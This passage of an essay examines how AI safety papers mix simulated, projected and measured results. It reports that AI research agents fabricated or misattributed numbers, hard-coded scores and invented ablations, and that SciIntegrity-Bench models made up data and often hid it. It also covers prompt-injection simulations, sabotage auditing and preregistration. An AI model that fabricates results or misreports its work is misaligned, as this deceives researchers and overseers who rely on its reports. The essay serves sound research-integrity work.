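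Canale also tested two extrapolations. A fit to all but the largest Pythia model predicted that model's cost within its margin of error. For sycophancy, a fit without the 72-billion-parameter model underestimated that model's cost. Canale then trained the model twice more, and both runs fell within the predicted range, so the first run was probably unusual. Nobody has tested an extrapolation beyond 72 billion parameters, and Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

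The labels mostly make clear which results are simulated, measured or exploratory. Captions mark the toy model's graphs as "toy-model output", the text describes its shifts as "illustrative, not estimates", and unplanned analyses are labeled "exploratory". Canale also released four browser games that players can run with either the toy model's exponents or the measured ones. The charts look much alike in both modes, so players have to rely mostly on the label to tell which exponents are in use.

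### Simulations that return their inputs

Simulation outputs are the hardest kind to read, because a simulation has trials, averages and error bars just like an experiment.

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe software that supervises robots controlled by AI agents. One part watches for violations, such as too much force, while the robot works, and in their simulation it detected 61.3% of them. The program decided at random whether each violation was detected, with a probability the researchers had set at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the environment. The four environments were equally common, so the average probability was 0.60. The paper proves that the detection rate should equal this average, then presents the 61.3% under the heading "Empirical confirmation".

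The result is implementation evidence. It confirms that the program draws its random numbers as intended, whereas a rate of 40% would have pointed to a bug. It does not show how often a real robot's sensors would detect too much force. Qin and colleagues attribute the extra 1.3 points to violations that lasted long enough for a second chance at detection. They may be right, but chance would also explain the difference, since the standard deviation across their five sets of trials was 2.0 points.

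The paper acknowledges part of this, calling the detection rate "a direct consequence of the watcher's probabilistic detection model" and explaining that the software never blocked a legitimate request because the simulation cleanly separates allowed from forbidden requests.

Two versions of the paper show how much a result can depend on the test setup. Both test a gate that blocks high-risk requests until a human approves them, with approvals simulated at random. The gate stopped every unapproved request in both versions. Without the gate, 34.2% of these requests went ahead in one version and 100% in the other, where no other component could stop them. This difference in setup nearly tripled the gate's apparent benefit, with no change in how any robot or person behaved.

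A measured effect can be much smaller than the one a simulation assumed. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulates prompt injection, assuming that a warning in the prompt divides the odds of obeying a hidden instruction by between 4.5 and 10. When the researchers tested the warning on a real model with 1.5 billion parameters, the model obeyed the hidden instruction in 20 of 144 trials without the warning and 18 of 144 with it. They estimate that the warning divided the odds by about 1.2, but they could not distinguish this from no effect. Judging from their p-value of 0.69, even the top of a 95% interval would be a factor of about 2.5, well below the smallest effect they had assumed.

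They reran the simulation with the measured rates, and its main conclusion about warnings still held. An attacker with ten tries succeeded 99.8% of the time without the warning and 99.5% with it. A simulation's conclusion can therefore hold even when an input is badly wrong, but it took a measurement to find that out. Other inputs are still assumptions, including a detector that catches 60% of attacks, and the paper labels them as assumptions. The check also covered only one small model, and a larger one might respond more to a warning.

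A simulation can also fail to implement its own assumptions. *When bad adjustment looks good* (Karim, 2026) examines Plasmode 0.1.0, a program used in medical statistics to compare methods of removing confounding, the differences between treated and untreated patients that distort a comparison. The program was supposed to give each simulated patient a probability of treatment based on their own characteristics. Because of a sorting error, nearly every patient got someone else's probability, and the confounding almost disappeared from the simulated data.

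Karim tested five methods on the faulty data, including two with deliberate mistakes and one that made no adjustment. All five looked nearly unbiased because there was almost nothing to adjust for. With the sorting error fixed, the two mistaken methods were wrong by 10 to 11 percentage points, while the two correct ones were wrong by less than one. An obvious check, comparing the share of patients treated with the share requested, would have missed the error. Karim had requested treatment for 30.0% of patients and the program treated 30.1%, even though 99.985% of them had the wrong probability.

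Karim recommends checking the simulated data for the relationship the simulation is supposed to contain. For a simulated comparison of AI safeguards, this would mean first confirming that the attacks succeed without a safeguard.

### A table of predictions

Some papers present expected results before any experiment. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes giving AI models a worldview, Simulation Theology, in which our universe is a simulation and whoever runs it needs humanity as a source of training data. An AI that accepted this would believe that someone is always watching it and that its existence depends on human flourishing. Habdank would tell the AI that people constructed the worldview and that nobody knows whether its premise is true.

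Habdank writes that the paper "reports no empirical results". It includes a table describing nine versions of a model for a future experiment. One gets the full worldview and one gets no further training. Others get only part of the worldview, such as an all-seeing observer or a threat of shutdown. Another gets ordinary safety training, one gets the worldview's rules without the worldview, and one gets an equally elaborate story unrelated to alignment. In the last column, headed "ST predicts", Habdank predicts that the full worldview will do better in every comparison.

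The table qualifies as a hypothesis because Habdank explains what each possible failure would mean. If the irrelevant story works just as well, the benefit comes from having a story. If the plain rules work just as well, developers should use the rules. The advantage should also grow with model size, and if it shrinks instead, the case for the worldview weakens.

The predictions are still fairly hard to refute. They give a direction but no size, so even a very small advantage would satisfy them if the experiment were large enough to detect it. Habdank also says that if they fail, the worldview's structure "should be reevaluated", which leaves room for revised versions. On the other hand, the table gives no percentages that a careless reader could copy as findings.

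I found no count of how many safety papers print expected results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) comes closest, with a plan to score at least 30 alignment papers on five features of how they handle evidence. The paper already reports that alignment researchers are best at admitting limitations in prose but rarely provide structured statements of uncertainty.

### How well people and models predict results

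If experts could reliably foresee the results of experiments, an expected result would be nearly as good as a measured one.

In a study posted on an online forum in 2026, researchers took four AI safety papers, kept the main finding of each and removed the other experiments. They then asked seven language models to propose up to 64 experiments that the complete paper would contain. Another model call judged which proposals matched a removed experiment. Between them, the models recovered all 8 of the missing claims in one paper but only 2 of 7 in another. The other five in that paper all involved a training technique that no model connected to the main finding. Results varied more between papers than between models.

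But the judge counted a proposal as a match if it described the right experiment, even if it predicted the opposite result. The study therefore measured how well models guess which experiments researchers will run, not how well they predict the results. It was also small, with four papers and four repetitions of each condition. After a reader questioned the test of whether models had already seen the papers, the researchers had to replace it.

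*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In it, researchers and ten AI models often failed to predict the outcomes of six safety experiments, even though the person running each experiment was one of its forecasters.

A forecast can still provide some evidence. If a researcher's yes-or-no predictions are right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, then a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. But readers seldom know a researcher's record, and people who propose a safeguard are probably not neutral about whether it will work.

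### How a qualifier gets lost

The words that mark a number as unmeasured often appear away from it, such as in a column heading, a caption or a methods section, so anyone who copies only the number omits them.

The abstract of Qin and colleagues' paper mentions that the experiments were simulations, and states that the framework "achieves a 96.2% ± 2.7% interception rate for unauthorized actions" and reduces unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%. It omits that Qin and colleagues chose the probability of detecting a violation, and that the 100% was inevitable because it came from simulated systems with no monitoring. The ± measures how much the program's output varied between sets of random numbers, though it could be mistaken for uncertainty about how robots behave.

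Another author, short of space, could cite the paper for the claim that runtime supervision cuts unsafe continuation by 78%. The arithmetic would be correct, but the citation would omit that the result came from a simulation. There appears to be no study of how often this happens in the safety literature.

Canale's abstract is less likely to be misread, because it identifies the toy model as such and ends by disclaiming any conclusion about frontier models. The introduction is easier to misread. Its claim that a world with a base exponent of exactly 1 exhausts its headroom is qualified by an opening phrase about "illustrative per-risk shifts", which a hurried reader could drop. A qualifier is harder to drop when it is part of the quantity's name, as in "simulated detection rate" or "assumed exponent".

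### The case for publishing projections

One could avoid these problems by publishing only measurements. This would be a loss, for several reasons.

People who design a test often lack the resources to run it. Habdank's experiment would require training eight versions of a model, preferably in several sizes and families, and Canale has run only reduced forms of the full measurement plan. If they publish their designs, somebody with more resources can run them, and critics can find mistakes while they are still easy to fix. Publishing predictions beforehand also makes them harder to adjust once the results arrive.

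A toy model also makes an argument precise enough to criticize. "Alignment will get harder as models grow" is difficult to dispute because it isn't clear what would count against it. With the model in Canale, readers can question why reward hacking gets a shift of +0.15 and see what happens if the shift is zero.

The main objection to publishing expected or simulated results is that numbers and graphs persuade people more than they should. Canale warns that readers may become alarmed if they take the toy model's runaway growth for a forecast, or complacent if they see a few measured exponents below 1. Authors could describe their experiment and leave out the expected numbers, which works for a benchmark that has no results yet. But a power calculation needs an assumed effect, and a hypothesis that predicts nothing cannot be proved wrong. It seems better to print the expected numbers, with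 the reasons for them, in the section that plans the experiment and to keep them out of the results table.

### Row (d) of the invented example

Row (d) lists an expected 60% fall in harmful requests by the file assistant. "Expected" is accurate, but readers can't tell from it what kind of number this is.

It might be a hypothesis, but then the paper should give a reason for it, and the reason isn't obvious. The assistant might make fewer requests after the gate blocks it, but it might equally well keep trying.

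The 60% figure might come from a power calculation. If the assistant attempts a forbidden deletion in 6% of runs without the gate, a 60% fall would bring this down to 2.4%. With 500 runs in each condition, a standard test would detect that fall about 80% of the time, the level researchers usually aim for. If the figure was chosen because 500 runs could detect it, it describes the experiment's sensitivity and may not be a prediction of what the assistant will do.

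Or the 60% might come from a simulation programmed so that the assistant makes fewer requests when the gate is on. It would then be one of the simulation's inputs, or close to it.

None of these readings makes row (d) evidence that the assistant is safe. The authors could have written the same number about an assistant that never changes its behavior, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 unless they have a good record as forecasters. If the expectation rests on an earlier experiment, that experiment is the evidence, and the table should report its result instead. If the authors then run the assistant and count 30 attempts in 500 runs with the gate and 30 in 500 without it, the measured fall is zero and they should remove the 60%. Keeping the 60% and deleting only the word "expected" would be far more serious, because it would present a projection as a measurement.

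## Numbers reported as measured that were not

Presenting a number as measured when nobody measured it is misreporting. Labeling a number "expected" is honest, even if the number turns out to be wrong.

Suppose the file assistant paper now reports, as a measurement, that the permission gate cut attempted forbidden deletions by 60%. If the researchers counted 30 attempts in 500 runs without the gate and 12 in 500 runs with it, the 60% is a measurement. If they made those counts while testing a different assistant, the observations are real but the number is *misattributed*. If a script generated a number near 60% and printed it as the result, the number is *fabricated*. Neither kind of number is evidence about this assistant.

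All of these would look the same in the paper. The definition of "unsafe" was enough to show that row (b) had only one possible outcome, but here a reader needs the number's *provenance*, the traceable link from a reported number to the run that produced it. (A labeled toy model such as Canale's is on the honest side of the line, because the paper states where its numbers come from.)

The best counts of such numbers cover AI-written papers across machine learning and other sciences. There seems to be no comparable count for AI safety papers written by people, and the rates below may not apply to them.

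### Checking 6,978 claims against the code

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, examined 144 AI-written papers that came with code. Three automated research systems produced 90 of them. The other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as the main authors. A coding agent checked each paper in four stages:

1. It listed every numerical result, and every figure, as a separate claim.
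2. It read the code and any stored results, looking for support or contradictions. This settled some claims.
3. It ran the code for the claims that were still open.
4. It gave each claim one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code or its output supports the claim | 50.0% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence | The agent could not check the claim | 28.8% (both verdicts together) |
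| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper's description | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the paper's description | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The procedure matches, but the reported number does not match its output | 3.0% |

The three kinds of fabrication add up to 21.2%. The agent's instructions did not allow it to call a claim fabricated just because the code was missing.

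"Fabrication" has a broad meaning here. Of the 1,174 fabricated experiments, 24.0% involved a wrong formula, where something was still measured, and 3.5% involved an ordinary bug. Hard-coded or simulated values replaced part of the experiment in 44.6%, or about 524 claims, and in another 64 the code used mock data in place of the real data the paper described. Claims with hard-coded, simulated or mock data make up about 8.4% of all claims, which is probably closer to the share of numbers that nobody observed. This figure is still approximate because a language model sorted the cases by cause.

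The most recent system, FARS, had fabrications in 0.4% of its claims, compared with 27% for the conference submissions. Of the 27 accepted conference papers in the sample, 16 contained at least one fabrication.

Six people with experience in AI research checked the 144 fabrications that the agent, Claude Code, had reported in 30 of the papers, and confirmed 142 (98.6% precision). Nobody searched the papers for fabrications it had missed, so its exact recall is unknown. However, a second coding agent, Codex, reported 337 fabrications in the same papers, and the experts confirmed 270. Unless the two agents divided the papers into claims differently, Claude Code missed at least 128 of these, and its recall was at most 53%.

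The conference's AI reviewers caught much less, raising concerns about 142 (13.8%) of the 1,027 fabricated claims that Chen and colleagues found in the submissions. Of the 49 reviews that caught something, about 31 pointed out a contradiction within the paper and only two pointed out that the code did not match the text.

### A success rate drawn around 0.85

*Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025), a conference submission, argues that people and AI systems should adapt to each other, instead of only the AI adapting. In its main experiment, an AI moves through an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles, seeing only the squares around it. A partner that sees the whole map sends it short messages. The paper discloses that this partner is a program standing in for a person.

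The paper defines the success rate as the share of episodes in which the AI reaches its goal within the step limit. It reports 85.5% ± 4.5% when both partners adapt and 70.3% ± 5.7% when only the AI does.

According to Chen and colleagues, the evaluation script produced the 85.5% by generating random numbers around a fixed base success rate of 0.85, not by counting episodes. Such a script returns about 85% however well the AI navigates, so its output has a likelihood ratio of 1. The ± 4.5% would then describe the spread of the random numbers.

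Qin and colleagues' simulated detection rate was also close to a probability they had chosen, but their paper explained this. Li and Song disclosed that the partner was simulated, but a reader would not infer from this that the score was simulated too.

An unexplained gap in the paper's own results is a warning sign. The paper reports results for 15 variants of the system, with changes such as a larger network or a looser limit on adaptation. None succeeds more than 15.6% of the time, and they do about 70 to 82 percentage points worse than the main version.

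The low figures look more like real counts, though of fewer episodes than the paper describes. All 15 are multiples of 1/32, as they would be with 32 episodes per variant. The paper describes five sets of 100 episodes per variant. With 500 episodes, a success rate could be 15.60% or 15.80%, but not the 15.63% in the table.

Li and Song do not appear to have replied publicly. They write that GPT and Claude drafted most of the code prototypes and that human researchers reviewed and validated all the code. It is therefore unclear who introduced the fixed rate, or whether Li and Song knew about it. In the abstract, they also report a 23% gain in robustness under unfamiliar conditions, which they describe as improved safety. Chen and colleagues' published example covers only the success rate, so it doesn't show where the 23% figure came from.

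### Mock values in the code

Claude Code also audited conference submissions for Agents4Science. One paper, on a search for new catalysts, reported that 82% of its candidate materials were stable. In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on the paper, Claude Code found that the code drew values at random under the comment "Mock DFT results for demonstration". DFT, or density functional theory, is a standard way to calculate the properties of materials.

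The random numbers don't explain the 82% either. One function in the code would make about a quarter of the candidates stable, and another would make about half stable. The paper's figure must have come from somewhere else. The audit mentions manual calculation, different code and fabrication as possibilities.

Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for another submission describes a script that checks for a data file and, if the file is missing or incomplete, writes a new one with hard-coded values that match a table in the paper. Anyone who ran the script without a complete data file would reproduce those values without repeating the calculation behind them.

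### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines how often unsupported numbers are invented rather than merely misattributed. It reanalyzes *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, audited the 135 submissions, and only 21 passed its integrity check.

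That count depends on the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 graded 30 of the submissions in a slightly different setup and passed 12, while the official judge passed 6. Two agents from OpenAI, which also makes the official judge, account for 17 of the 21 passes. Favoritism probably doesn't explain their lead, because Claude also found the OpenAI agents' submissions the cleanest.

Few of the failures involved outright cheating. The paper's description did not match the code in 52% of the relevant checks, and reported numbers could not be traced in 38%, but only 1% of checks for hard-coded values failed. Typical papers reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

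Human annotators labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, and the annotators traced 158 to the right source. The other 53 were unsupported, and 47 of those existed in the agent's files under a different experiment, metric or run. When the sample is weighted to represent all the numbers in those papers, the share of unsupported numbers that existed elsewhere in the files is 81%.

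In one case, a score of 0.9992 credited to a new method belonged to the baseline it was meant to beat. In another, the reported value of 1.57 matched only a line recording how long a step had taken. The remaining six numbers did not appear in any file, but the agents did not necessarily invent them. Some came from earlier literature, and the agents may have calculated others while writing.

Crediting a baseline's score to a new safeguard can mislead readers as badly as inventing a score, but the two errors have to be prevented differently. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting numbers into papers directly from result files instead of retyping them. This would prevent much of the misattribution, but it wouldn't stop a script from writing invented numbers into the result file.

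### Why searching for the number fails

Searching an agent's files for a reported number is a weak way to check it, because a misattributed number is in the files by definition. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this search accepts 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers. It also accepts essentially every supported one, so a match is only about 1.05 to 1.15 times as likely for a supported number as for an unsupported one.

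A reported number can also match a value in an agent's files by coincidence, because the files can contain thousands of values. When the researchers slightly altered the reported numbers, 88% of the altered numbers still matched a value in the files.

Their provenance checker therefore also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label the value in the files. It uses no language model and works as follows:

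1. Take each number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, together with the surrounding words or the table's labels and caption.
2. Collect the values in the agent's result files, with their labels and file names. Leave out the paper's own text, the code and the agent's notes, because a number written there does not show that a run produced it.
3. Find the values that round to the reported number.
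4. Score each match by how well its words overlap with the words around the number.
5. Repeat the scoring for up to ten decoys, which are nearby values such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 for a reported 0.4583.
6. Certify the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and beats every decoy's.

If C is the set of words around the number and E the set of words attached to the stored value, the score is

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

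For example, if C has nine words, E has four, and three words are in both, the score is 3/(√10 × √9), or about 0.32.

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The best match in the agent's files, 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored 0.38, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported 0.1000 as an encoder's result. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

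The decoys are there to catch coincidences. Without them, the checker would certify 18.9% of deliberately wrong numbers. With them, it certifies 1.3%.

The researchers compared several methods on 129 numbers they had not used to tune any of the methods. The annotators had traced 94 of these numbers to the right source.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 94) | Other numbers wrongly accepted (of 35) |
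|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 94 | 33 |
| Provenance checker | 51 | 6 |
| Language model shown the best matches | 91 | 11 |
| Checker and language model both accept | 51 | 1 |

### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker fails to certify many numbers that can be traced. Human annotators could trace an estimated 57% of the uncertified numbers in the sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues held back for the final test, and 72% in the earlier sample. Anyone who assumed that an uncertified number was untraceable would therefore be wrong more often than right.

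Some of its misses involve sentences that report several results. Such a sentence contains many words unrelated to any one result, which lowers the score. In other cases, a log line or a vaguely labeled entry happened to score higher than the right one.

The same caution applies to the 28.8% of claims that Chen and colleagues' agent could not check. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* on one submission is a good example. It confirms that the code computes the test pass rates, but marks a reported pair of medians "Cannot verify" because the submission included no output to compare them with.

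Certification shows that a recorded result supports the number, but the experiment behind that result may be worthless. If a script generated a random success rate around 0.85 and saved it as "success_rate", the checker would probably certify it.

### Why the two studies differ

One study seems to describe AI systems that invent results, and the other describes systems that mix up real ones. Their headline figures are easier to reconcile than these descriptions suggest, because 21.2% is a share of all claims, while "four in five" is a share of only the unsupported numbers.

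The two studies also define fabrication differently. Chen and colleagues told their agent to count a number taken from another run as fabricated. Under that rule, many of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues call misattributed would be fabrications.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. Fabricated results of every kind made up only 206 of the 1,479 fabrications in the first study, far fewer than the fabricated experiments. Part of that gap may come from a labeling rule under which the agent recorded only the experiment when a claim had problems with both the experiment and the result.

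The studies also looked for different faults. Chen and colleagues' agent checked whether the code did what the paper described, so it could catch a fixed success rate in a script. The provenance checker and the annotators who labeled the numbers looked for a recorded result that supported each number.

The AI systems may also have behaved differently. The benchmark's judge looked for hard-coded values and almost never found any. The benchmark tested recent agents, whereas the first study included systems from 2024 and 2025, and its newest system had by far the lowest fabrication rate. Newer agents may be able to run experiments that older ones had to fake. But the tasks, fields and available files also differed, so the two studies can't establish this.

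### The pressure to produce a result

Chen and colleagues think AI research systems take shortcuts when an idea is too hard for them to implement. For instance, a system that cannot compute a complicated metric may hard-code a value for it.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested how models behave when they cannot honestly finish a task. In one scenario, the model had to analyze sensor readings from a file that contained only column headings. Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave average vibration levels and bearing temperatures, and wrote a maintenance schedule for four machines that were not in the file.

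The researchers ran the benchmark's 33 scenarios on seven models. They judged 15.6% of the 231 runs to be misconduct and another 18.6% to be flawed in other ways, for a total of 34.2%. The results varied by type of scenario. For example, no model tuned its system on test data or reported only its favorable metrics.

The researchers also ran the three scenarios with missing data using a second prompt, which left out the original's orders not to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. Each model attempted each scenario three times with each prompt.

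| Outcome | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the report with made-up data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
| Did so without disclosing it | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

The pressure apparently had little effect on whether models made up data, but a large effect on whether they disclosed it. The evidence is weaker than 63 runs would suggest, because when a model repeated a scenario, it nearly always did the same thing about making up data. The paper also states that every model generated data in all three scenarios, which seems inconsistent with the 57.1% in its table.

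Yang and colleagues found that models often mentioned a problem in a limitations section but left the main findings, tables and recommendations unchanged. A reader who looked only at the results would mistake the made-up data for real data.

Requests for more evidence, like an order to finish, can lead an AI system to invent results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from an existing paper, tries to improve on its method and writes up the result. It reports that requests for ablations, experiments that remove one component to see how much it contributes, led to invented ones. The system runs its ablations before it starts writing, so a request during the writing stage is easier to satisfy with text than with a new experiment.

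The system's own checks would not necessarily catch code that makes up results. The system marks a program as free of bugs if running it produces a result file, so a script that writes made-up numbers to a file would pass this check.

### Errors of automated auditors

Automated auditors also make false statements. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) examines the code of BadScientist, a study that tested whether AI reviewers can recognize fabricated papers. It wrongly lists as a "critical" problem that the models the code calls for, "gpt-5", "o3", "o4-mini" and "gpt-4.1", do not exist in OpenAI's public interface.

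All four models are real. Li and Song used GPT-5 for their submission to the same conference, and Miyai and colleagues used o4-mini. The audit is dated October 2025 but describes the models available "as of January 2025", so Claude Code probably relied on outdated knowledge from its training. The audit's other main objection, that the submission only linked to its experimental results instead of including them, was more reasonable.

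The same kind of mistake could affect Chen and colleagues' counts. Under their instructions, a model name is evidence of fabrication if no such model ever existed in the stated source, and about 45 of the fabricated experiments involved an unavailable model or dataset. The human check suggests Claude Code made few false accusations in that study. Codex made 67 false accusations on the same 30 papers, and for at least 54 of those, the human experts thought the evidence was insufficient to decide.

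Yang and colleagues tried using language models to score their benchmark, giving the models a checklist for each scenario and either the final report or the full record of the run. Accuracy stayed below 85%, so they labeled the runs themselves. They did not measure how well the human annotators agreed with one another.

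## Preregistration and what it cannot repair

A number can come from a real run of the right experiment and still mislead. For example, if researchers try twenty versions of an experiment and report only the one that worked, readers can't tell how easily the result could have arisen by chance. Preregistration addresses this problem. Before collecting data, researchers post their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis on a site that records the time, and afterwards they report any departures from the plan.

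*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argues for preregistration in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. It also recommends a stronger version called a registered report, in which reviewers judge the plan before any results exist. If they accept it, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds, provided the researchers follow the plan. A study that finds no effect then has the same chance of publication as one that finds a large effect, and reviewers can correct a faulty design before anyone runs the experiment.

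A registration turns an expected result into a prediction that can fail. The file assistant paper projects that the permission gate will reduce harmful requests by 60%. Registering this figure, along with how requests will be counted and how large a shortfall would refute it, would prevent the paper from claiming after a measured 10% fall that it had only predicted "some reduction".

Medicine adopted registration first. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries. Psychology followed after a project published in 2015 repeated 100 studies and found statistically significant results in only 36% of the repetitions, compared with 97% of the originals. AI research has been slower. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, write that AI conferences and journals do not require registration, and that workshops on it at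 NeurIPS, a leading conference, attracted few submissions in 2020 and 2021.

### One experiment run 2,430 ways

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues for preregistering experiments that use AI agents as participants. The researcher has to choose a model, the prompt wording, the randomness setting, a rule for refusals and a method for extracting answers, among other things. Most of these choices have no obviously correct option, and a paper usually reports only one combination.

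Psychologists also have many choices, but recruiting people takes money and time, which limits how many versions of a study they can try. Conventional AI benchmarks are quick and cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed. Experiments on agents are quick, cheap and flexible, so a researcher can try dozens of versions in an afternoon without reporting them.

Vaccaro showed how much the choice of specification can matter by testing language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. The design combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. An anchoring index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models'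 scores ranged from negative, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models and reported that they consistently anchor like people, or picked others and reported that they don't anchor at all.

The full range probably exaggerates the danger, since each specification covers one model and one question, whereas a careful researcher would average over several. Part of the spread may also reflect real differences between models. Vaccaro presents the demonstration as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor.

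In the proposed registration template, researchers record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the rules for excluding answers, and the statistical test. If an AI model will grade the answers, they also record its version and instructions. Researchers who plan to check several models or prompts must list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards.

In the template, researchers also report how many prompts they tried in pilot runs, on which models, and whether the results influenced their hypotheses. Someone who tried fifteen prompts and registered the fifteenth may have done nothing wrong, but readers should know about the other fourteen. Plans may depend on early results if the rule is fixed in advance, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. Finally, researchers confirm that they have not started collecting data.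 Nobody can check most of these statements, and Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, though a written record makes lying riskier.

### A registered safety study

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, registered a study of whether safety scores still hold when a model works inside a scaffold, the software that organizes a model's calls and tools. It compared four arrangements:

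- Direct: the model receives the question and answers it.
- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator.
- Critic: a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first may revise it once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into smaller ones, separate calls answer those, and a final call combines the answers.

Six leading models from February 2026 each answered 2,617 questions under each arrangement, which produced 62,808 records. After exclusions, 60,112 remained. Most of the excluded records came from an error in which an older Gemini model answered 2,000 questions in place of the intended model.

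The questions came from tests of social bias (BBQ), sycophancy, truthfulness (TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions) and whether models refuse the right requests. The registration set a margin of 2 percentage points within which Gringras would treat a scaffold as equivalent to asking the model directly. It also contained several more specific predictions.

| Registered prediction | Result |
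|---|---|
| The critic reduces sycophancy | Confirmed: non-sycophantic answers rose by 2.1 points |
| Scaffolds produce more "unknown" answers to ambiguous bias questions | Not confirmed: the critic did (96.8% to 98.6%), ReAct did not |
| The critic causes more refusals of harmless requests | Not confirmed: 30.9% to 32.0%, within chance |
| Scaffolds make no difference on TruthfulQA | Wrong: 83.5% direct, 87.6% with the critic, 64.2% with map-reduce |
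| Safety changes step by step as scaffolds become more complex | The trend was significant, but nearly all of it came from map-reduce |

Across all four tests, the share of safe answers was 75.9% direct, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic were within the 2-point margin. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

The average conceals large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

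### Why the score fell

Three of the four tests are multiple-choice. When a model split a question for map-reduce, it usually left the answer options out of the earlier calls, which did most of the processing. Only the final call had the complete question. Gringras therefore reran 200 of the bias and truthfulness questions with the options added to every call.

| Model | Safe answers out of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
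|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

On an earlier project page, Gringras attributed 40–89% of the fall to disruption of the test format rather than to a failure of alignment. But the repaired version of the test also told the models to consider the options, so the recovery could have more than one cause, and in the revised paper Gringras writes that the fall can't be divided into a format part and a reasoning part. Anyone who scores these models this way will see the fall, but much of it probably has little to do with how safely they would behave.

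Gringras had registered the comparison of scaffolds, but proposed the missing options as an explanation only after seeing the results. The paper also labels a later experiment on question formats exploratory, even though its design was fixed before the data came in. In that experiment, the same models gave non-sycophantic answers to 33.7% of multiple-choice questions and 53.3% of open-ended versions. The two formats were scored differently, which may account for some of the gap.

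### What the registration caught and what it missed

The registration was useful when the scoring changed. It specified that an AI judge would decide whether a model had refused a request, but an earlier version of the paper searched the answers for keywords instead. Gringras later returned to the registered method and compared the two. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. In one, DeepSeek appeared to get 14.2 points worse under one method and 3.6 points better under the other. Without a registered method, an author could have kept whichever result looked more interesting.

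The paper also lists remaining departures from the preregistered plan. Gringras added a sixth model, replaced the main statistical model, and, because of a configuration error, used a shorter output limit than planned for the scaffolds. A follow-up experiment was supposed to use new questions but reused 600 from the main study, and Gringras never ran the registered tests on it, so the paper presents its results as descriptive only.

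The most revealing mistake was in the registered plan, whose sycophancy questions asked about facts, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. A model could answer them all correctly and still flatter every user. Gringras noticed the problem, registered proper sycophancy questions in an addendum, and kept the old ones as a control with no safety content. The table's one confirmed prediction rests on the replacement questions. If nobody had noticed, the study could have followed its registration exactly and still reported a sycophancy score that didn't measure sycophancy.

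### The debate in language research

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) is a reply to van Miltenburg and colleagues, written as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The skeptic's strongest example is a study of a version of BERT, an early language model, that was trained on many languages. The researchers found that it could transfer what it had learned from one language to another, and that it did this best between languages with similar grammar. They could hardly have predicted which similarities would matter.

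Supporters answer that exploratory work doesn't need to be registered as long as it is honestly labeled. Skeptics worry that registration will become a mark of prestige and that supervisors will steer students toward safe, predictable hypotheses. This seems like a real drawback, but it comes from how reviewers might treat unregistered work, and they can choose to treat it well.

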